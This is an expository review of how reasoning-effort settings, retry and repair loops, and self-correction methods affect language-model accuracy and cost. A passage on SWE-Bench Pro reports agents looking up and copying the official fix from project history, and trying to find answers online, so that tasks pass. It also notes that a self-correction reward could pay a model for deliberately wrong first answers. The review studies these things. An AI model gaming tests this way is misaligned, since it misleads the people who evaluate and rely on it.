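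Much of this is probably luck. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at either of two settings. With one run per setting, it would lose about 14 tasks and gain about 14, even though the setting made no difference. GPT-5.6-sol's split of eight to five is also unremarkable, since 13 coin flips come out at least that uneven more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. They also examined published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per level, and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when going from high to xhigh. Luck can still affect results over four runs, because an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail all four attempts 24% of the time. The reversals still matter to a user who runs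 a task once, because paying for a higher setting doesn't guarantee solving a task that a lower one would have solved.

Results from newer models are more encouraging. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each higher setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% at low, 45.1% at medium, 47.6% at high and 51.8% at extra-high. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at their top setting than at medium.

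The benefit of a high setting also depends on how hard the question is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) sorted 160 puzzles by how difficult people found them. On the hardest third, the small model gpt-oss-20b scored 53.8% at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. On the easiest third, high effort gave no significant advantage.

### Paying more for the same result

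To separate cost from success, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. More effort could not improve the success rate on these tasks, yet the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increase was usually smaller; on Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5-fold from low to xhigh for GPT-5.6-sol and 3-fold for Claude Sonnet 5.

Reasoning tokens are only part of the cost of running an agent, because the agent rereads its history at each turn and the provider charges for that input. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol always solved, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, and the total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

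For the same reason, switching reasoning off can cost more. GPT-5.6-luna needed an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, which made running it without reasoning 4.6 times as expensive. When a user needs a working result, failed attempts also add to the cost. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent almost the same number of tokens per solved task at every effort level, because it solved fewer tasks at lower settings.

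Sun and colleagues also count the user's waiting time as a cost. Valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, the wait for GPT-5.6-sol raises the total from $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which will often be wrong.

### Looking up the fix

Some of the apparent gain from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from cheating. The test's software environments include each project's history, which in many cases contains the change that solved the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read this reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. On one task, with reasoning off, the agent solved the problem from its description in 15 calls. At xhigh it did much the same work, then searched the history, copied the official fix over its own and checked that the two files matched. Both runs passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost five times as much.

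Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, then ran the tasks again. In the original environment, GPT-5.6-sol had improved from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. In the corrected one, it scored 59.1% at both levels, even though it still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh. GPT-5.6-luna's gain from extra effort shrank from 45 points to 9. But Kimi K3 still improved with extra effort, from 54.5% to 70.5%, as did DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 54.5% to 72.7%. There were only 44 tasks, so all these figures are uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction.

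Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, often with the same result. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest effort to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Occasionally the extra work did damage. On a task to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the test required, while its run at lower effort passed.

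### Starting low and escalating

No single effort level suits every task. When Sun and colleagues showed models each task description and asked them to pick the lowest effort that would work, the models' choices were not consistently better than assigning levels at random.

Raising the reasoning level only after a failure worked better. In this method, which the study calls naïve laddering, the model first tries a task at its lowest reasoning level, and an outside check determines whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model starts over at its highest level. Compared with always using the highest level, this reduced the typical model's costs by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, including the cost of both attempts.

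On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. But four of the eight models became more expensive, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88.3% more.

A simple formula explains the difference. If a low-effort attempt costs a fraction c of a high-effort one and succeeds a fraction s of the time, the average cost relative to always using high effort is

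c + (1 − s).

Escalation therefore saves money when c is smaller than s. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, c was about 0.40 on the tasks it always solved and s was 0.76, so the predicted saving was about 37%. The actual saving was less than half of that, probably because the retried tasks are the hardest ones, which cost more than average.

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the policy from their recorded runs instead of running it live. They counted a task as solved if either the lowest or the highest level had solved it, so the result could never be worse than the highest level alone. Escalation also gets two attempts, while the fixed setting gets one. A fairer comparison, from the DeepSWE runs, gives every policy a second attempt after a failure. Each cell shows the success rate and the average cost per task.

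| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two attempts at the top level solved the most tasks for every model, so escalation saves money but solves fewer tasks. Escalation looks worthwhile for GPT-5.6-sol, because starting at the top costs about $73 for each additional task solved. For GPT-5.6-luna, each additional task costs only 87 cents. Starting at the top would be better for Luna, since it solves almost nothing on this test at low effort.

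All of these figures assume a check that is never wrong, because the study used the tests' own graders. On Terminal-Bench, high-effort retries solved about ten tasks that GPT-5.6-sol had failed at low effort. If the check had accepted half of the wrong answers, only about five of those tasks would have been retried, and escalation would have solved no more tasks than the top setting alone. A check that rejects correct answers makes the user pay for a second attempt that may be worse than the first.

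A programmer with thorough tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can use escalation today, if an agent's retry starts from a clean copy of the files. The model's own assessment of its work is a poor substitute for these checks. On a Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed.

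## Revising an answer after outside feedback

When an answer fails a check, a model can start again, or it can use the result of the check to fix what it wrote. Coding agents do the second all the time. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that works on a bug report by writing a change, running the project's tests, reading the error messages and revising. Outside feedback can also come from a proof checker or an answer key. (The next section covers revision that relies only on a model's opinion.)

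### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of this idea. It divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model, and the loop runs as follows.

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task. Its prompt includes any notes in memory.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It might run tests, compare the answer with a key or apply a hand-written rule.
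3. If the attempt passes, the loop ends and the system submits it.
4. If it fails, the self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and the earlier notes. It then writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
5. The note goes into memory, which usually holds only the last one to three notes, and the actor tries again.

The model's weights never change, so everything the system learns is in the notes.

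One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first try, it opened several drawers and then went to desk 1, which had a mug and a lamp. It took the mug and then began looking for a lamp, although it had just seen one. It walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch on the lamp from there. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

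The agent wrote in its note that it had searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also wrote that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

The diagnosis was mostly wrong, since the order didn't matter and the successful attempt took the mug first anyway. Remembering where the lamp was did help, because the second attempt began in the same room with everything back in its place.

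### What Reflexion gained

The source of the feedback varies by test, which affects what each result means. All the rows below use GPT-4 except ALFWorld, which uses GPT-3.

| Test | Feedback | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Task completion, and a rule for spotting stuck runs | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, searching Wikipedia | Answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, passages supplied | Answer key | 68% | 80% |
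| HumanEval, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Self-written tests | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Self-written tests | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | Self-written tests | 7.5% | 15.0% |

With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. A rule ended a run if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The result is fairly strong because the agent without Reflexion could also restart after a failed run, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials.

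HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, software reported whether the answer matched the answer key. Someone asking a real question has no answer key, so these scores measure how well a model can recover after being told its answer is wrong. That feedback is also a hint, because it rules out the answer the model just gave.

The notes did seem to help beyond the hint. In one comparison, Shinn and colleagues put the previous attempt in the prompt without a note. Adding a note raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points.

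Reflexion didn't always help. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products on a shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't useful. They think the task needs more varied searching than the notes encouraged. A weak open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### When a passing test is wrong

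For the programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests for each problem, and a computer ran them. This is only partly outside feedback, because the model also wrote the expected results. If it misinterprets the problem, it can write a wrong program that passes a wrong test.

Python programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong far more often on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, than on HumanEval (16.3% versus 1.4%). Shinn and colleagues blame these false passes for the drop from 80% to 77%. At that rate, accuracy would have reached only about 84% even if every MBPP program had passed its tests.

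But false passes probably don't explain the whole drop. If a wrong first draft passes, the loop submits it unrevised, which is no worse than having no loop. Unless the drop below the baseline is due to chance, the loop must also have turned some correct programs into wrong ones. It had many opportunities to do so, because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms less harmful than false passes, because the model may identify the test as faulty and leave its program unchanged.

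They also tried removing parts of the method on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model had no way to check whether a program was already right, so it kept editing and broke some working programs. With tests but no written explanation, it got the failures as feedback, but its fixes didn't raise the score. The pattern makes sense, but each 8-point gap is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence for exactly how much each part contributes.

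### Repairing or starting again

Reflexion's HumanEval gain has another possible explanation. The 80% baseline is the score for one program per problem, while Reflexion could write several. Some of the 11-point gain might have come from the additional attempts even if the model had learned nothing from its failures. (A later section compares long chains with independent attempts more generally.)

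*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing the same total number from scratch. The models saw the results of the real tests, explained each failure and then wrote a new program. On APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4's result depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two first drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs.

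More first drafts help because they make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct program. Repeatedly repairing the same bad draft is usually a waste.

When GPT-4 repaired its own code, its explanations of the faults were often the weak point. Olausson and colleagues had human programmers explain the faults in 40 incorrect programs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3% with its own. On the hardest problems, the programmers' explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. Some of the programmers' explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

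These models are now old, but the same question has come up again with small models that run on a laptop. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Some retries started from scratch, while others started with the failed program and different amounts of feedback.

| What the model sees on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
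|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Compared with no retries, the smallest model gained 18 points from starting again, while test output appears to have given it 12. Seeing the failed program made the two smaller models do worse than they did when starting again. The differences for the largest model are too small to be meaningful.

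Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to write it out again. When the model was shown the old program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started again without it. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying somewhat, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting again.

The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts, probably because their failed programs were closer to correct. Two DeepSeek models showed the same pattern.

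İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where the model had already failed a problem eight times. Each method got four new attempts. Starting again solved 26 cases. Showing the model its failed program solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised this to 26. The test results therefore helped, whereas Verma found no measurable benefit from them, but they only made up for the harm of showing the failed program. Their benefit reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be reliable.

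Larger models make better use of errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Repair raised every model's score, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. At least three-quarters of the HumanEval gain came in the first two rounds. For four of the models, Arimbur also used HumanEval to compare writing one program and repairing it up to four times with writing five programs from scratch.

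| Model | Repair | Fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The advantage for Llama 3.3 70B is only four problems. The fresh programs were also sampled with more randomness than the repairs, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts, but the comparison favors repair because repair stopped at the first program that passed, while the other method always generated all five. Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 236 programs with repair and 820 with fresh attempts, which works out to about 475 tokens per program for repair and 280 for fresh attempts. Fresh attempts might well have used fewer tokens overall if they had also stopped at the first success. When Verma used the same stopping rule for both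 methods, fresh attempts used fewer tokens at every model size.

How easy a program is to repair depends on what is wrong with it. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong output. The error message identifies an undefined name, but when a program gives the wrong output, the model has to find the faulty logic itself.

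Some of the reported gains also have little to do with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low first score partly because its written reasoning sometimes prevented the software from extracting its code. On 50 competitive programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. A model can easily fix that kind of problem after seeing an error message.

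All these experiments used short, self-contained programs, which a model can quickly rewrite from scratch. An agent that starts again in a large codebase may lose hours of useful work, so repair is probably a better option there than in these experiments.

### Repairing proofs

Mathematical proofs are good for testing repair because the feedback is precise. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, reports which step failed and what remains to be proved.

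In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write whole proofs and to fix failed ones using Lean's error messages. In the main tests, the model could revise each proof twice. With 32 attempts per problem, these revisions raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems. On PutnamBench, which has 644 harder problems from a university competition, they raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

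Fresh attempts needed more tokens to do as well as attempts with repair. The model scored 89.8% on MiniF2F with 64 fresh attempts and 90.5% with 128, while the token limits meant that 32 attempts with repair could use no more tokens than about 43 fresh ones. With a higher token limit and up to five revisions, 32 attempts reached 92.7%, about one problem more than the 92.2% from 8,192 fresh attempts.

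Removing the error messages lowered the score significantly, so this model was using information in them. Verma's result was different, but the two experiments also differed in almost every other way. Lin and colleagues used a larger model, trained it to make repairs and gave it more specific feedback.

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, worked out when repair is the better choice. Let p be the chance that a fresh proof succeeds and r the chance that a repair succeeds. If a system makes n attempts, of which m are fresh and the rest are repairs, its chance of solving the problem is

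1 − (1 − p)^m (1 − r)^(n − m).

This is higher than the chance with n fresh attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, exactly when r is greater than p. Suppose a fresh proof succeeds once in 1,000 tries and a repair once in 100. Then 256 fresh attempts have a 23% chance of solving the problem, while 6 fresh attempts and 250 repairs have a 92% chance. The formula treats all failed proofs as equally easy to repair, which they aren't, but it explains why repair helps most on hard problems.

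Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 further on its own failed proofs and their corrections. Before each attempt, their system chose between writing a new proof and repairing any earlier one. The prompt for a repair included only the failed proof and its errors, without the history behind it, to keep the prompt short.

With 256 attempts per problem, the original prover solved 41 PutnamBench problems without repair, and the new system solved 104 when it randomly chose which proofs to repair. Using a second model to estimate which proofs were worth repairing raised this to 110. More training alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version trained only on complete solutions solved 44.

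The MiniF2F results fit the formula. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, writing fresh proofs solved 20 and repeatedly repairing the last failed attempt solved 16. On the 38 hardest problems, fresh proofs solved 4, repeated repair solved 5, and using the second model to choose between them solved 10. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a system should be able to both start afresh and repair a failed attempt.

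Even the successful system usually failed to fix an error. On the hardest MiniF2F problems, it fixed the most common error, an unfinished goal, 0.34% of the time. It never fixed some other types of error. Repair worked because the system could try many times and Lean could detect the rare success.

On PutnamBench, repair also cut output tokens by almost half, from 925 million to 476 million. But input tokens rose from 54 million to 510 million, because the model had to process failed proofs and error messages. The total hardly changed, so repair saves money only if output tokens cost more than input tokens.

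Much larger systems have since solved nearly all of PutnamBench. Li and colleagues list Aleph as solving 668 problems with a budget of $1,400. That count appears to include newer problems that they left out of their own test.

Some systems also change their approach when repairs fail. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes one that sends failed proofs and Lean's error messages back to Goedel-Prover-V2. If the repairs don't work, the system splits the theorem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one.

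### When the feedback itself is unreliable

Lean checks a proof the same way every time, but many tools that agents use fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 177,700 tool responses across nine agent tests, and 14% were errors. An agent that treats a temporary outage as its own mistake may abandon a good plan.

Strong models also have trouble with unreliable feedback. In one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% when the tools gave unreliable responses.

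Dong and colleagues also tested Reflexion on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Reflexion raised the model's average score on five tests of tool use from 40.2 to 44.7, but lowered its score on VitaBench, the test where it did worst, from 11.4 to 6.8. Training the same model on examples of successful recovery raised the average to 58.6. A small model may need to learn how to recover from errors before it can benefit much from a note about them.

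### What to check before trusting a feedback loop

An evaluation should first measure how often wrong answers pass. This requires a separate check that the model never sees, such as hidden tests or a person reading a sample of the accepted answers. İşcan, for example, counted a problem as solved only if the program also passed hidden tests. If the model is given the tests that determine its score, it can fit its program to those cases without solving the general problem.

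The more times a model retries, the more likely weak tests are to accept a wrong program. Suppose the tests accept one wrong program in ten, and the model can't solve the problem. If the attempts are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will pass, in which case the loop stops and reports success.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns that tests the model writes itself are noisy and tend to share the mistakes of the code written alongside them. Writing the tests from the specification before any code exists should help, though it won't catch a misunderstanding of the specification. An agent should also not be able to edit the tests or find the official solution, since the agents that Sun and colleagues studied often looked up the solution.

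False alarms are easy to measure by running the tests on answers already known to be correct. If many of these answers fail, the model will often revise answers that already work. Tool errors can also be false alarms, so a failed call is worth repeating before asking the model to rethink its plan.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Lin and colleagues report that people examined a sample of the unsolved problems in an older set translated into Lean and found that over 80% of the sample had been translated incorrectly.

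The repair loop should also be tested against fresh attempts with the same token budget and stopping rule. If repair does no better, fresh attempts are preferable because they are simpler and can run in parallel. Otherwise, two rounds of repair are a sensible starting point for short programs, followed by a fresh attempt if the error remains.

Someone should read the notes the model writes, because even an accurate error message can lead it to a wrong diagnosis. Tayal and colleagues warn that bad lessons kept in memory carry the mistake into later tasks. Notes that apply only to one room, such as where the lamp is, should be deleted when the agent moves to another.

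## Revising an answer without outside feedback

Without tests to run or an answer key, a model has to judge its own answer. The models of 2023 judged their own reasoning badly, even though spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. Asking them to revise an answer to a reasoning question usually made it worse. Results have since improved in mathematics, where a model that criticises and revises its own proofs can now solve olympiad problems.

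### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of self-correction. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the answer using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, or until the model finds nothing more to improve. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

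In one example, the model wrote a program that used a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The model's feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and the next version used the formula.

The table gives GPT-4's scores on the paper's seven tasks.

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
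| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving GSM8K problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The two conversation scores are the shares of comparisons that each version won, so they add up to 100. A 49-point gain means that judges preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original.

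Specific feedback worked best. On the sentiment task, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general advice and 0 when it rewrote its answer without feedback.

Performance on math problems hardly improved. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, so it rarely tried to revise them. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Apparently, the model could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't find them on its own.

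### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Other early studies had reported large gains on reasoning questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated two of these experiments with and without the answer key the originals had used. Software used the key to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right, while in the runs without it, whether the answer changed depended only on the model. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds.

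| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

The answer key prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and on multiple-choice questions it also eliminates each wrong option the model picks. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer, two guesses would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The rise to 89.7% is therefore very weak evidence of better reasoning.

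When the model revised without the answer key, part of the loss of accuracy came from the wording of the request. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. After a prompt to review its answer and "find problems" with it, the model reported a mistake in its calculation and ended up with a wrong answer.

Prompts with more neutral wording did less harm to a stronger model. GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91% with each of three neutral prompts, a loss of one to three questions out of 200. Llama 2 still lost more than 20 points with every one of them.

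Huang and colleagues also re-examined a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing text that uses all the given words. The original first prompt didn't clearly state that every word was required, while the feedback step had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words in one attempt. Self-Refine had reached only 67.0% with the original prompt, and applying it to the better first answers lowered their score to 75.1%.

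*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems across the literature up to May 2024. For example, Reflexion used the answer key on HotpotQA. In studies of harmful text, researchers asked the model to remove offensive content only at the revision stage, though they could have asked it to avoid such content from the start. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for initial answers contained examples with the wrong labels. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model reliably correcting itself on general tasks in a fair comparison.

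They allow exceptions for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is simpler than answering the original question. It is also easy to check whether a sentence contains five required words, or whether a calculation using four given numbers comes to 24. Long arguments are usually harder to check than these examples.

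Despite this criticism, revision may still be useful for writing. Someone may not know what tone or layout they want until they see a draft, so they can't specify it in the first prompt. But when the requirements are known, stating them at the start takes less computation and seems to work better.

### Fixing and spoiling answers

A simple model explains why revision can lower accuracy even when it corrects many mistakes. Suppose each round fixes a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

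p′ = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p).

Accuracy stops changing when the number of answers fixed equals the number spoiled, so that a(1 − p) = bp. Solving for p gives the limit

p* = a / (a + b).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − a − b. Starting from p₀, accuracy after t rounds is therefore

p(t) = p* + (1 − a − b)^t (p₀ − p*).

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the limit is 67%, so a model that starts at 70% accuracy slowly gets worse, even though it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If b is only 0.01, the limit is 91%, and accuracy rises from 70% to 72% after one round, 79% after five and 84% after ten.

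The starting accuracy matters as much as the two rates. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix. With a = 0.10, it gains from revision only if b is below about 0.5%. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% in the first round, so it must have spoiled at least 4.2% of its right answers, and more if it fixed any wrong ones. ChatGPT, by contrast, approved nearly every answer in the Self-Refine experiment, so both rates were close to zero and accuracy barely moved.

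The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every question and in every round, which is unlikely. Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. A fifth of its wrong answers are slips, and each round it fixes half of the slips that remain. It can never fix its other wrong answers. Then a is 10% in the first round and 5.6% in the second, and it keeps falling as fewer slips remain. Accuracy never gets past 76%, whereas it would approach 100% if a stayed at 10%.

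In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit, with the letters a and b swapped, and use it to decide when a model should revise. Their system estimates the chance that the first answer is right. If that chance is above the limit, the system submits that answer. Otherwise it calculates how many rounds it needs to reach a target. In the example with a limit of 91%, going from 70% to 80% takes six rounds, and a target of 95% cannot be reached.

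The formula matched real results fairly well. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the calculated limits were on average within 2.9 points of the measured accuracy across five mathematics tests. However, Wang and colleagues describe calculating the rates from revision runs on each dataset, so the match may be more a check of the formula than a forecast.

With at most eight rounds, the rules for when to revise and when to stop raised the model's accuracy from 91.2% to 95.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.7% to 63.3% on the 2024 AIME, though another table in the paper gives 70.0% for what appears to be the same AIME setting. The rules also cut the tokens used on AIME by almost half. But a separate model, trained to score mathematical reasoning, rates each answer, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can judge its own work.

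### Training a model to correct itself

Training might produce good self-correction even if prompting can't. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tested this, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before this training, the model's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any.

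The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning. In a version of STaR, the model trained on its own successful corrections, but it still changed many right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which it left a right answer alone prevented most of these errors, but the model also fixed fewer mistakes. Another method, Pair-SFT, matched wrong solutions with right ones to create artificial corrections, and it produced a gain of 1.8 points. When the researchers added right answers to this data too, the model stopped changing its answers altogether.

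Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. Second, the model can learn to give its best first answer and then repeat it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts avoids the first problem, because the model trains on its own current mistakes. The model still learns to repeat its first answer, because repeating a good one gets as much reward during training as correcting a bad one.

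Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do well by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

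Suppose α is 2. Two right answers earn a total reward of 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. The model could therefore earn more by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. It doesn't seem to have done this on MATH, where first-answer accuracy rose to 60.0%. A penalty for drifting too far from a reference model may have helped prevent it.

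The table shows results on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns are the rates a and b, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR, with right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
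| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In one example, a model trained with SCoRe had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. The model first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and got 24 and the correct remainder of 3.

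Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The practical benefit is smaller, because reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% without any revision, and SCoRe's second attempt beat that by only 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500.

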